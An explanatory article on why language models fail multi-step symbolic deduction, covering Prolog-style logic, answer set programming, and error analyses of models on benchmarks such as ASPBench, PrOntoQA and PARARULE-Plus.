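# Why language models fail multi-step symbolic deduction

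## Facts, rules, variables and three possible answers

Symbolic deduction means working out what follows from stated facts and rules based only on their form. Suppose that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cal. Suppose also that every parent is an ancestor, and that a parent of someone's ancestor is also that person's ancestor. Then Ann is an ancestor of Cal, whatever the names refer to. A deduction has several steps when one conclusion serves as a condition for the next. Computers have performed such deductions reliably for half a century. Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, runs programs by deduction, and Datalog, a simpler relative that appeared in 1977, lets people query databases with facts and rules.

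Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work differently. They have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and they answer a deduction problem by continuing it. Their answers are often right. When one is wrong, a Prolog or Datalog engine can supply the correct answer and every step that leads to it, so researchers can look for the step where the model made a mistake. An example with a family of three is enough to introduce the logic involved.

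### A program of four lines

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cal).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).                   % direct rule
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).   % recursive rule
```

The words `parent` and `ancestor` are predicates, which name a property or a relation. Lowercase names such as `ann` stand for particular individuals, and capital letters are variables, which stand for anyone. The top two lines are facts, statements that hold from the outset and contain no variables; `parent(ann, bob)` means that Ann is a parent of Bob. The other two lines are rules, in which `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and text after `%` is a label for the reader. By the direct rule, X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y. By the recursive rule, which has `ancestor` on both sides, X is also an ancestor of Y if X has a child, Z, who is an ancestor of Y.

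To use a rule, one has to say who its variables are. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in the section *Proofs and Substitutions* of its 2023 edition, defines a substitution as a set of pairs that assign a term (an individual or another variable) to each of several variables. In the notation `{X/ann, Y/cal, Z/bob}`, ann takes the place of X, and so on. Applied to the recursive rule, this substitution produces an instance of it:

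```
ancestor(ann, cal) :- parent(ann, bob), ancestor(bob, cal).
```

Every occurrence of a variable in a rule must get the same replacement. Z occurs twice in the rule, so bob must replace it in both places. A line with bob in one place and cal in the other would look like a use of the rule but would not be an instance of it, and nothing in the program would support its conclusion.

A derivation is a sequence of rule applications that leads from the facts to a conclusion. Its depth is the number of rule applications on the longest path from the facts to the conclusion. `ancestor(bob, cal)` has depth 1 because the direct rule yields it from a given fact. `ancestor(ann, cal)` has depth 2 because the recursive rule needs `ancestor(bob, cal)` before it can apply. A subgoal is a statement that one must establish on the way to the query, such as `ancestor(bob, cal)` when the query is `ancestor(ann,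 cal)`.

### Deriving the same answer forwards and backwards

Forward chaining starts from the known facts, applies every rule that fits, adds the results to the known facts, and repeats until a round brings nothing new. On the family program it goes like this:

| Round | Rule | Substitution | Conditions | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | direct | `{X/ann, Y/bob}` | `parent(ann, bob)` | `ancestor(ann, bob)` |
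| 1 | direct | `{X/bob, Y/cal}` | `parent(bob, cal)` | `ancestor(bob, cal)` |
| 2 | recursive | `{X/ann, Z/bob, Y/cal}` | `parent(ann, bob)`, `ancestor(bob, cal)` | `ancestor(ann, cal)` |

Round 2 adds only `ancestor(ann, cal)`. The recursive rule would need a parent of Ann to build on this fact, and the program includes none. A third round therefore adds nothing, and the process stops with five facts, two given and three derived.

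An earlier edition of the textbook, under the heading *Bottom-Up Proof Procedure*, compares the method to building a house on the part that already stands. The method is attractive because its properties can be proved. With three individuals, the direct rule has 9 instances and the recursive rule has 27, so a program can go through all 36. It must halt, because only 18 statements about these people are possible with two predicates and each pass adds at least one. Everything it adds is true if the facts and rules are true, since each instance of a true rule is true. It also eventually derives every variable-free statement that follows from the facts and rules.

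Backward chaining starts from the query and looks for subgoals that would prove it. It keeps a list of statements still to prove and finishes when the list is empty. The numbers on the variables below mark the fresh copy of a rule made for each use.

1. The query is `ancestor(ann, cal)`. The direct rule yields it under `{X1/ann, Y1/cal}`, provided that `parent(ann, cal)` holds. No fact or rule supplies that, so this attempt fails.
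2. The recursive rule also yields the query, under `{X2/ann, Y2/cal}`. Two subgoals remain: `parent(ann, Z2)` and `ancestor(Z2, cal)`.
3. The fact `parent(ann, bob)` settles `parent(ann, Z2)` under `{Z2/bob}`. The substitution applies to everything still on the list, so the remaining subgoal becomes `ancestor(bob, cal)`.
4. The direct rule yields this under `{X3/bob, Y3/cal}`, provided that `parent(bob, cal)` holds.
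5. `parent(bob, cal)` is a given fact and needs no substitution. The list is empty and the derivation is complete.

The return from the dead end in step 1 is an essential part of the method. *Proof Search*, a chapter of the Prolog course by Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz (2003), uses "choice point" for a place where several facts or rules would fit, and "backtracking" for the return to it. Suppose Ann had another child, Eve, and the program listed `parent(ann, eve)` above `parent(ann, bob)`. Prolog would then put eve in place of Z2, find that Eve has no children, return to the choice point and try bob. Prolog often picks wrong individuals in this way, but the mistakes do no harm because it keeps a record of the alternatives it has not yet tried.

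Forward and backward chaining do different unnecessary work. The fact `parent(cal, dan)` has no bearing on whether Ann is an ancestor of Cal, so it would be a distractor, meaning an unneeded fact or rule. If we add it, forward chaining will derive that Cal, Bob and Ann are all ancestors of Dan. Backward chaining for `ancestor(ann, cal)` never considers Dan, though it does some unnecessary work on Eve.

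### Unification, and why variables need new names

Each step of backward chaining has to decide whether the conclusion of a rule fits a subgoal, and under which substitution. Finding a substitution that makes two expressions identical is unification. When only one of the two contains variables, the operation is called matching, and it is the easier case: `parent(ann, Z2)` against the fact `parent(ann, bob)` leaves nothing to decide except the value of Z2. Forward chaining on programs like this one never needs more than matching, since the known facts contain no variables. (Prolog courses, the one by Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz included, often use "matching" for both.)

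When a query contains variables, unification has to handle variables on both sides. For example, the query `ancestor(ann, W)` means "whose ancestor is Ann?" Unifying it with the direct rule's conclusion, `ancestor(X1, Y1)`, requires X1 to equal ann and Y1 to equal W. The resulting substitution, `{X1/ann, Y1/W}`, gives the subgoal `parent(ann, W)`, which matches a fact when W is bob. The substitution `{X1/ann, Y1/cal, W/cal}` would also make the two expressions identical, but it sets W to cal when nothing in them requires that, and it gives the subgoal `parent(ann, cal)`, which fails. Solvers therefore look for a most general unifier, which restricts the variables only as much as the match requires.

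Unification can also fail. `ancestor(V, V)` does not unify with `ancestor(ann, cal)` because matching the first arguments makes V equal to ann, and matching the second would then require ann to equal cal.

A variable's name has meaning only within its own rule. Both rules in the family program use X and Y, but the X in the direct rule is unrelated to the X in the recursive rule. If they were the same variable, the derivation above would break at step 4. By then the recursive rule has set X to ann, but the direct rule needs X to be bob to yield `ancestor(bob, cal)`. X can't be both, so unification would fail and a valid derivation would be lost.

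The trouble arises even with a single rule, because one derivation may need it more than once. In the textbook's example, a person born in S is also born in L if S is part of L. To get from the singer Shakira's birthplace, Barranquilla, to Colombia, the derivation uses this rule twice, with Atlántico in place of S the first time and Barranquilla the second. The clash can be avoided by giving the rule's variables names that occur nowhere else each time the rule is used, which logicians call renaming the variables apart. A solver that didn't do this would miss some derivations but would still prove nothing false, since a clash only blocks a step. Someone working by hand may instead write a variable's new value where the old one belongs, and so reach a false conclusion.

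### True, false and unknown

`ancestor(ann, cal)` is true because a derivation exists. `ancestor(cal, ann)` is harder to classify. Backward chaining tries the direct rule under `{X1/cal, Y1/ann}` and finds no fact `parent(cal, ann)`. It then tries the recursive rule under `{X2/cal, Y2/ann}`, which requires a child of Cal, `parent(cal, Z2)`, and finds none. There are no other rules to try. Whether the right answer is "false" or "unknown" depends on a convention that the four lines don't state.

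Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that can't be derived counts as false. The textbook's section on the *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of an electrical system whose user lists only the switches that are up, so any switch missing from the list is down. The assumption turns each "if" into "if and only if". Cal is then an ancestor of Ann exactly when Cal is a parent of Ann or a parent of some ancestor of Ann. Cal is nobody's parent under this assumption, so neither condition holds and `ancestor(cal, ann)` is false.

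Under the open-world assumption, a statement is not false just because it is missing. The four lines allow a world in which Cal is both Ann's grandchild and her parent, which is absurd for people but not excluded by any rule. According to the textbook, plain facts and rules never entail that anything is false. Here, a world in which every `parent` and `ancestor` statement was true would satisfy all four lines. `ancestor(cal, ann)` is therefore unknown. A reader who feels that it must be false is drawing on knowledge of families, which benchmark designers often prevent by using predicates with names like P1.

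For an open-world answer of "false", the program needs a way to state falsehood. Strong negation provides it: `-p` is the explicit statement that p is false, and it needs a derivation like any other. One more rule will do for the family:

```
-ancestor(Y, X) :- ancestor(X, Y).
```

Nobody is an ancestor of their own ancestor. Under `{X/ann, Y/cal}`, this rule derives `-ancestor(cal, ann)` from `ancestor(ann, cal)` at depth 3. The answer to a query p is true if the program establishes p, false if it establishes `-p`, and unknown if it establishes neither. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions for one of its benchmark tasks.

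| Query | Closed world | Open world | Open world with the extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ancestor(ann, cal)` | true | true | true |
| `ancestor(cal, ann)` | false | unknown | false |
| `ancestor(ann, ann)` | false | unknown | unknown |

In the bottom row, the extra rule would make `ancestor(ann, ann)` false only if `ancestor(ann, ann)` were already established, and it is not.

Default negation, written `not p`, is a different thing. It is a condition that holds when no derivation of p exists. Consider:

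```
has_child(X) :- parent(X, Y).
childless(Y) :- parent(X, Y), not has_child(Y).
```

Cal counts as childless because nothing shows that Cal has a child. If `parent(cal, dan)` is added, that conclusion no longer holds. Default negation lets new information remove a conclusion, whereas with plain facts and rules, extra facts can only add conclusions. A railway crossing is the usual illustration of how default negation differs from strong negation. A driver who relies on `not train` crosses whenever there is no report of a train, while one who relies on `-train` crosses only on a positive report that the line is clear.

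Even the meaning of `not` varies between test sets. PARARULE-Plus is a large collection of artificial deduction problems, two to five steps deep. Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrologMCP* that a `not` in its rules is checked only against the facts given at the start, not those derived later. On that reading Bob would be childless as well, since `has_child(bob)` is derivable but not given. An answer may therefore differ from the answer key because of a different reading of `not` rather than a faulty step.

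The answers also require different amounts of work. One derivation of p is enough to answer "true", but answering "unknown" requires ruling out every derivation of both p and `-p`. Forward chaining does this by running until it can derive nothing new. Backward chaining may never stop. Given only the rule `p :- p`, for example, it keeps replacing p with p. Answering "unknown" before the search is complete is unjustified, and if the premises do settle the query, the error is a premature "unknown".

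### How a language model attempts the task

A language model receives the facts, rules and query as text and produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one and appends it to the text. If the reply must be a single word, the model has to do all the work of forward or backward chaining, in some form, within the computation that leads up to that word.

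Alternatively, the model can write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), to write a long chain of thought before answering. A chain of thought partly serves as a solver's list of known facts, because once the model has written "Bob is an ancestor of Cal", every later token can depend on that line.

Still, a language model only loosely resembles a solver. It does not automatically store the facts it derives, so if it does not write the line about Bob and Cal, it has no such line to use later. It has no list of untried alternatives to return to, and no procedure that guarantees it will try every rule on every individual. As Mensfelt and colleagues note, it also has no mechanism to ensure that each step follows logically from the one before.

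Their own experiment suggests how much the written steps can matter. On 400 PARARULE-Plus problems with yes-or-no answers, where guessing would get half right, GPT-4.1 was right 76.2% of the time when told to reply with a single word. The reasoning model o4-mini was right 99.8% of the time, averaging 896 tokens per answer against GPT-4.1's 2. These are different models, so the gap is not purely the effect of writing more. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 allowed a comparison within one model, scoring 98.8% without its reasoning mode and 100% with it. But its supposedly one-word answers averaged 160 tokens, so it was probably working the problems out in text either way. On problems where the peculiar reading of `not` changes the result, accuracy fell to 95% for Claude in reasoning mode and 94% for o4-mini.

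Ren and colleagues found a related pattern among 14 models from 2025. Among models of similar size, those that wrote longer chains of thought solved more problems, although larger models did better overall while writing less. The models did fairly well when judging a single statement but much worse when listing a complete set of statements that the program supports, which is closer to forward chaining. But those programs also contained default negation and rules with alternative conclusions, so the length of the list was not the only difficulty.

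Three errors recur when models fail on problems like this, and the query `ancestor(ann, cal)` can illustrate all three. A model may skip an intermediate step, never establishing `ancestor(bob, cal)`, which the recursive rule needs to reach the answer. It may substitute the wrong individual for a variable, such as cal for Z, and then look for a descendant of Cal and find none. Or it may stop and answer "unknown" because `parent(ann, cal)` is not among the facts.

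## A derivation that two models failed to complete

All three errors can occur in a single answer. Ren and colleagues print an example program from ASPBench, the benchmark they released in July 2025. Two models went wrong in this way on the program, while a third found the derivation.

ASP stands for answer set programming, a descendant of Prolog. An answer set is a complete list of the statements that a program supports. Plain facts and rules have exactly one answer set, which forward chaining produces. Default negation complicates this because whether `not p` holds depends on everything the program can derive, including conclusions that come later. In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz solved this problem with a test that starts from a guessed set of statements. The test deletes every rule that has a condition `not p` where p is in the set, removes the remaining "not" conditions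 from the other rules, and runs forward chaining on what is left. If the result is exactly the guessed set, that set is an answer set.

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

For the candidate {p}, the test deletes the rule for q and shortens the rule for p to the fact p. Forward chaining gives {p}, so the candidate passes. {q} passes by the same reasoning, and this program has two answer sets. The candidate {p, q} fails because the test deletes both rules, leaving nothing to support either statement.

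### How ASPBench works

ASPBench has three tasks with 1,000 problems each, and every problem is written both in symbols and in English. In the entailment task, the model reads a program with exactly one answer set and decides whether a query is true, false or unknown. In the verification task, it decides whether a candidate set is an answer set of the program. About half are, and the others differ from a real answer set by one change, such as a missing statement or a flipped sign. In the computation task, the model writes out a complete answer set. These sets average 22 statements, and one omission makes the whole answer wrong.

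A generator writes the programs. It starts with a skeleton of rules, linked at random so that no chain of links leads back to its start and every chain ends at one final rule. It then places a predicate on each link, so that the conclusion of one rule is a condition of the next. Each predicate gets, again at random, no negation, strong negation, default negation or both. Next the generator fills in variables, which it calls V0, V1, V2 and so on, and supplies facts for the rules at the start of each chain. Where a rule has the condition `not p`, it supplies the fact `-p`; where a rule has `not -p`, it supplies `p`. (The rules would work without these facts too.)

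The generator then adds extra facts and rules, many of them distractors, and replaces the individuals with names such as Scott. It replaces the predicates with codes such as P1, or with related or random words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts. A solver called DLV2 then computes the answer sets, which provide the correct answers. Entailment problems have about 11 rules and 10 facts on average, and the longest chain in each has one to seven rules.

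Ren and colleagues tested eight general models and six reasoning models, and the table gives results for seven of the 14. The entailment and verification columns report macro-F1. The F1 score for an answer such as "false" combines the share of the model's "false" answers that are correct with the share of truly false queries that it labels "false". Macro-F1 averages these scores over the possible answers, and a perfect score is 1. The computation columns report the share of problems for which the model gave exactly the right set.

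| Model | Entailment, symbols | Entailment, English | Verification, symbols | Computation, symbols | Computation, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.859 | 0.600 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.297 |
| o4-mini | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.800 | 0.645 | 0.604 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.850 | 0.958 | 0.692 | 0.290 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.674 | 0.708 | 0.547 | 0.256 | 0.158 |
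| GPT-4o | 0.563 | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.347 | 0.386 | 0.410 | 0.021 | 0.028 |

The top four rows are reasoning models. Three of them almost always judged a single query correctly. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 0.563 on symbolic input, and GPT-4o mini did about as well as guessing among three answers. Every model did worse at computing a whole answer set, though by very different margins. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 82% of the symbolic sets exactly right but only 30% of the English ones. Some of that gap may come from grading, since Ren and colleagues had to match English sentences to a formal answer key. On their hand-collected classic puzzles, which have more complicated rules, the best model computed only 26% of the sets correctly.

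### The coptic_church program

One entailment problem has 16 facts, 21 rules and the query `coptic_church("Savannah", "Matthew")`. Its predicates carry random words, so their meanings are no help. Only five facts and seven rules contribute to the answer. They stand below with the individuals in lowercase and a label for the step that uses each rule. The rules follow the order of the derivation, and some conditions have changed places, neither of which affects the answer:

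```
-squash_ball(savannah, david).
-wall(savannah, matthew).
-changing(matthew, david).
slope(savannah, scott).
attacker(matthew, scott).

% step 1
restaurant_dining_area(V3) :- attacker(V1, V2), -squash_ball(V0, V3),
                              not -salt_food(V1, V3).
% step 2
-launching(V2) :- attacker(V1, V2), -squash_ball(V0, V3),
                  not -salt_food(V1, V3).
% step 3
arsenic(V0, V1) :- slope(V0, V2), -wall(V0, V1), -changing(V1, V3).
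% step 4
-preamble(V1) :- arsenic(V0, V1), restaurant_dining_area(V3),
                 not changing(V1, V3).
% step 5
rocks(V2, V2) :- -preamble(V2), not asset(V2), not pomegranate(V2).
% step 6
deadwood(V2) :- rocks(V0, V1), -launching(V2),
                not -send_rocket_into_space(V0, V2).
% step 7
-coptic_church(V0, V1) :- arsenic(V0, V1), deadwood(V2),
                          not stagehand(V1, V2).
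```

The derivation takes seven rule applications:

| Step | Conclusion | Substitution | Conditions it rests on | Must not be derivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `restaurant_dining_area(david)` | `{V0/savannah, V1/matthew, V2/scott, V3/david}` | `-squash_ball(savannah, david)`, `attacker(matthew, scott)` | `-salt_food(matthew, david)` |
| 2 | `-launching(scott)` | same as step 1 | same as step 1 | `-salt_food(matthew, david)` |
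| 3 | `arsenic(savannah, matthew)` | same as step 1 | `-wall(savannah, matthew)`, `slope(savannah, scott)`, `-changing(matthew, david)` | |
| 4 | `-preamble(matthew)` | `{V0/savannah, V1/matthew, V3/david}` | steps 1 and 3 | `changing(matthew, david)` |
| 5 | `rocks(matthew, matthew)` | `{V2/matthew}` | step 4 | `pomegranate(matthew)`, `asset(matthew)` |
| 6 | `deadwood(scott)` | `{V0/matthew, V1/matthew, V2/scott}` | steps 2 and 5 | `-send_rocket_into_space(matthew, scott)` |
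| 7 | `-coptic_church(savannah, matthew)` | `{V0/savannah, V1/matthew, V2/scott}` | steps 3 and 6 | `stagehand(matthew, scott)` |

The last column needs checking against the entire program, including the 14 rules that the derivation doesn't use. No rule has a conclusion about `salt_food`, `changing`, `pomegranate` or `send_rocket_into_space`, and no fact matches a forbidden statement. The fact `salt_food(matthew, david)` is harmless because it has no minus sign. The program contains nothing about Matthew and `send_rocket_into_space`, which is enough to satisfy the condition in step 6.

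`asset(matthew)` is not derivable. One rule has a conclusion about `asset`, but it requires a `stagehand` statement without a minus sign, and the only rule with a conclusion about `stagehand` yields `-stagehand`. This also means `stagehand(matthew, scott)` is not derivable, which settles step 7.

The answer is "false" because the program proves the strong negation of the query. Two other rules conclude `coptic_church`, but both require `-restaurant_dining_area` for some individual, and no fact or rule supplies it. The longest path runs from step 1 or 3 through steps 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the derivation has depth 5.

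### Where the models stopped

Ren and colleagues summarize three responses. The one from OpenAI's o4-mini follows the table closely. It derives `arsenic(savannah, matthew)` and `restaurant_dining_area(david)`, uses them to get `-preamble(matthew)`, then `rocks(matthew, matthew)`, and arrives at "false".

DeepSeek-R1 started well too. It derived `arsenic(savannah, matthew)` and `-launching(scott)`. The deadwood rule then left it needing a `rocks` statement, and it worked backwards:

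1. The rocks rule yields `rocks(scott, scott)` if `-preamble(scott)` holds.
2. The preamble rule yields `-preamble(scott)` if `arsenic` holds between someone and Scott.
3. The arsenic rule yields that if `-wall` holds between someone and Scott, and no such fact exists.

Each of these lines is correct, and `-preamble(scott)` is not derivable. But the deadwood rule doesn't require a `rocks` statement about Scott. Its condition is `rocks(V0, V1)`, and neither variable appears in the `-launching(V2)` condition that brought Scott in, so the model could have tried any of the four individuals. It had already derived `arsenic(savannah, matthew)`, the statement that singles out Matthew.

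Scott was the wrong substitution, but Prolog might also have tried it and then backtracked. DeepSeek-R1 instead treated the failure of one instance of the rocks rule as the failure of the whole rule. It concluded that it could not derive any useful `rocks` statement, and therefore could not derive `deadwood(scott)` or `-coptic_church(savannah, matthew)`. Finding no derivation of the query, it answered "unknown". Premature "unknown" answers like this one are the most common kind of error across ASPBench's entailment task.

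Qwen3-14B, a much smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, failed at the same point. It needed `rocks(V0, V1)`, reported that this was "not derived", abandoned `deadwood`, and also answered "unknown". The account doesn't mention any individual the model tried, so it shows that the model missed a subgoal but not that a wrong substitution was the cause.

### Why Scott?

DeepSeek-R1 may have made this choice because the deadwood rule and the rocks rule both contain a variable called V2. In the deadwood rule, V2 is Scott because of `-launching(scott)`. The V2 in the rocks rule is a separate variable, but a model that has just written "V2 = Scott" might carry the value over.

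That habit would work almost everywhere else in the program. If Savannah replaces V0, Matthew V1, Scott V2 and David V3 in every rule, all 16 facts and the query fit the conditions of the rules exactly. The same is true, with other names, of the other two programs that Ren and colleagues print. This is probably a by-product of the generator, which in their own example turns `P1(V1)` into a fact by replacing V1 with a name. Five of the seven steps in the derivation above use this assignment of names. The exceptions are step 5, where V2 has to be Matthew, and step 6, where V0 has to be Matthew.

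Another possible explanation is that Scott appears in 11 of the 16 facts. Two of these, `-pomegranate(scott)` and `-asset(scott)`, use the predicates in the rocks rule's "not" conditions. A model looking for facts relevant to that rule would find only facts about Scott.

Ren and colleagues tested neither explanation. They varied the names of predicates but not the names of variables. Averaged over the 14 models, the entailment score was 0.665 when predicates had codes such as P1 and about 0.70 when they had words. For the strongest models the difference was negligible.

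A renaming test could separate the two explanations. It relies on what logicians call alpha-equivalence: consistently renaming the variables of a rule leaves its meaning unchanged. As *Names Don't Matter* (2026) puts the consequence, a model that handles interchangeable symbols properly should give consistent outputs whichever ones it reads. For the coptic_church program the test needs only small edits, none of which changes the correct answer:

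| Version of the program | Individual tried first if the name V2 carries over | Individual tried first if the facts attract the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Scott | Scott |
| Rocks rule written with a fresh variable, W | no particular one | Scott |
| Rocks rule written with V3 | David | Scott |
| `-pomegranate` and `-asset` facts moved from Scott to David | Scott | David |

The experimenter would run every version many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and would record which individual the model tried as well as its final answer. One program would not be enough, so the experimenter could also randomly rename the variables in every rule across all 1,000 entailment problems and use a solver to confirm that the answers stay the same. A drop in scores would then suggest that some of the success on ASPBench depends on variable names that happen to match.

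In a similar test, Zhou, Li and colleagues (*LGMT*, 2026) rewrote logic problems without changing their logic and checked whether six models, including GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, changed their answers. Renaming predicates and individuals was among the changes that affected the models most. But the problems were in English, where a rule like "all social media applications have chat features or video features" has no named variable that could carry over. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) comes closer by renaming the variables in 1,051 advanced mathematics problems. One version uses deliberately misleading names, such as `primeFieldOrder` for an ordinary real number.

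### One program, and newer models

The coptic_church problem is a single case that Ren and colleagues selected, and it is not typical of DeepSeek-R1, which scored slightly higher than o4-mini on symbolic entailment. In their example of the computation task, o4-mini is the weaker model. It leaves out three statements and wrongly claims that its list is complete, while DeepSeek-R1 computes the answer set correctly. Ren and colleagues say such errors "often" come from faulty unification or an unexplored path, which is plausible, but these examples can't show how often.

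All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones do far better on some related problems. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 programs with default negation and asked for answers under four readings of "not", two of them based on answer sets. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. But these programs contain no variables, so the models never had to choose an individual or make a substitution.

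The problems in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) did use variables, and the models had to decide whether a query was provable. All eight reasoning models were nearly perfect on short derivations. At depth 20 the best of them, GPT-5.5, was right 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its wrong answers of "unprovable" resemble the ones above. According to the summaries of its reasoning, it starts correctly and then claims that a necessary fact is missing when it is there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this for 97 of the 100 provable queries at depth 22.

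Those long programs do not require the step that DeepSeek-R1 failed. Their rules have conditions such as `q(Y, X)` and `s(X)`, which use only variables from the rule's conclusion, so the query fixes every value. The query does not fix V0 and V1 in the deadwood rule's condition `rocks(V0, V1)`, so the model has to find out who they are.

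## Omitted intermediate steps

On the coptic_church program, Qwen3-14B needed a `rocks` statement, did not derive one, and gave up. Its response omitted a subgoal. An exact definition helps here, because several less serious things look much the same. A response omits a subgoal if

- every derivation of the answer passes through that subgoal,
- the response never states it, and
- the response never validly reaches a statement that depends on it.

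The last condition allows for ordinary brevity. Suppose that cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals. Someone who writes "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a mammal" has left out a step the conclusion depends on, that Fae is a carnivore, but the conclusion is still correct.

### Steps that resemble an omission

PrOntoQA, a set of artificial deduction problems, comes with a vocabulary for telling these cases apart. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built it so that a program could judge each sentence a model writes on the way to its answer. Their running example is in English, and most of it translates into these lines:

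```
cat(fae).
carnivore(X)    :- cat(X).
-herbivorous(X) :- carnivore(X).
mammal(X)       :- carnivore(X).
vertebrate(X)   :- mammal(X).
```

The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The derivation has depth 2, and `carnivore(fae)` is its only subgoal. Saparov and He sort possible sentences by whether they follow from what came before, by how many rule applications they take, and by whether they help:

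| What the model writes | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore." | canonical | one use of one stated rule, on the way to the answer |
| "Fae is a carnivore." | valid, but not a single step | the model uses the rule about cats without writing it down |
| "Every cat is not herbivorous." | valid in a broader sense | two rules merge into a new one that bypasses `carnivore(fae)` |
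| "Every carnivore is a mammal. Fae is a mammal." | valid but misleading | true, but being a mammal has no bearing on the question |
| "Every carnivore is a cat." | invalid | the rule runs the other way |

A misleading step starts from statements in the correct proof and ends in one outside it, so the label marks where a response leaves the proof. If the model then writes that Fae is a vertebrate, that statement is also true but still outside the proof.

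The table has no row for omissions because each category describes a sentence that is present in the response. A checker can detect an omission only by looking at the whole response and finding no unbroken path from the facts to the answer. Even this test can't always distinguish a deduction from a lucky guess. If a model writes "Fae is a cat" and then directly "Fae is not herbivorous", the checker accepts the second sentence because it does follow, but the model could have guessed it, since there were only two possible conclusions.

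### InstructGPT's wrong turns

Saparov and He could check thousands of responses because a small fixed grammar generates all the sentences in PrOntoQA. A program can use the same grammar to parse each sentence of a model's chain of thought into a formula. It then checks whether the formula follows from the problem and the sentences already accepted, and in how many rule applications. The most lenient score counts a proof as correct if accepted sentences connect the facts to the conclusion, even if other sentences are invalid.

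In September 2022, researchers tested several OpenAI models on problems that required one, three or five rule applications, after showing each model eight solved examples. Only the largest, a version of InstructGPT (a forerunner of ChatGPT), did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented words such as "wumpus", about 93% of its steps were valid by the strict standard and about 6% were invalid. But when the problem listed its rules in the reverse of the order the proof used them, only 54.5% of its five-step proofs were correct. In the failed proofs, the first departure from the correct path was most often a valid but misleading step. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first with an invalid step.

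One failed proof shows how this happens. The problem says that Alex is a zumpus and asks whether Alex is hot.

1. The model correctly derived that Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus.
2. Two rules now applied. One says that a dumpus is not hot, which settles the question. The other says that a dumpus is a vumpus. The model used the second.
3. From there it derived that Alex is a numpus, and no rule in the problem says anything about numpuses.
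4. The model made up a rule, that numpuses are jompuses. This led back to zumpus, where Alex had started.
5. It noted that zumpuses are feisty and answered "True". The right answer is "False".

The model missed the last statement, `-hot(alex)`, and made up a rule two steps after the misleading step. Forward chaining would also have derived that Alex is a vumpus, but it would have applied the other rule in the same round. The model therefore failed because it never went back to the rule it had skipped, rather than because it took the misleading step.

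InstructGPT sometimes returned to the correct proof after straying from it, but this became less likely the further it strayed. Saparov and He tried to teach it to recover by showing it solved problems that included a wrong turn and the recovery from it. The share of correct proofs stayed at 55%. Sampling 40 answers per problem and keeping the one with the highest total probability gave 56%. With 100 problems in each trial, neither figure is a real improvement.

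When the problems used true statements about real animals instead of invented words, InstructGPT did as well on five steps as on three, partly because it could skip steps whose results it already knew. A test with familiar content can therefore hide omissions.

These results are now out of date, since the reasoning models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested rarely failed on short derivations. Still, Saparov and He's conclusion that models take sound individual steps but have trouble choosing among them has persisted, and it should be checked against newer models.

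### Are single steps safe?

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, tested the simplest steps there are, those that need only one premise. Some of their questions ask the model to rewrite a statement, for instance to turn "No fish are mammals" into "No mammals are fish". Others give a premise such as "All dogs are mammals" and ask whether a second statement about dogs and mammals is true, false or undetermined. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025. Five of them cover the range:

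| Model | Rewriting | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| o3 | 97.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.4% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4% | 55.6% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that even the best models have systematic deficiencies, but the details suggest a milder conclusion for the top two reasoning models.

Nearly all of o3's errors in judging fall on four kinds of question. One asks whether "All S are P" implies "Some S are P". In traditional logic it does, because "All S are P" is assumed to imply that some S exist. In modern logic it does not, because "All S are P" holds even when there are no S. The other three kinds depend on the same assumption. The benchmark follows the traditional convention, but its prompt mentions only "classical categorical logic", which a modern reader could take to mean either. o3 scored between 23%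 and 38% on these four kinds and made one error in 735 questions on the other eight. It seems to have applied the modern convention consistently.

Gemini's one very low score, 10% on 50 questions that asked for the contrapositive of "No S are P", may also come from the answer key. A contrapositive swaps the two terms and negates both. According to the key, "No S are P" has no valid contrapositive. But the benchmark accepts weakened rewritings elsewhere, such as turning "All S are P" into "Some P are S", and the same weakening gives a valid result here, "Some non-P are not non-S". If Gemini gave that answer, the benchmark marked it wrong even though it follows the rules the benchmark applies elsewhere.

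GPT-4.1, one of the weaker models, rewrote "Some S are not P" as "Some S are non-P" only 27% of the time, and no assumption about empty classes affects that inference. Single steps were therefore nearly reliable for the best reasoning models of 2025 but far from reliable for general models of the same period. Rewriting a general statement is also a different skill from applying a rule to an individual, which is what the steps in PrOntoQA require.

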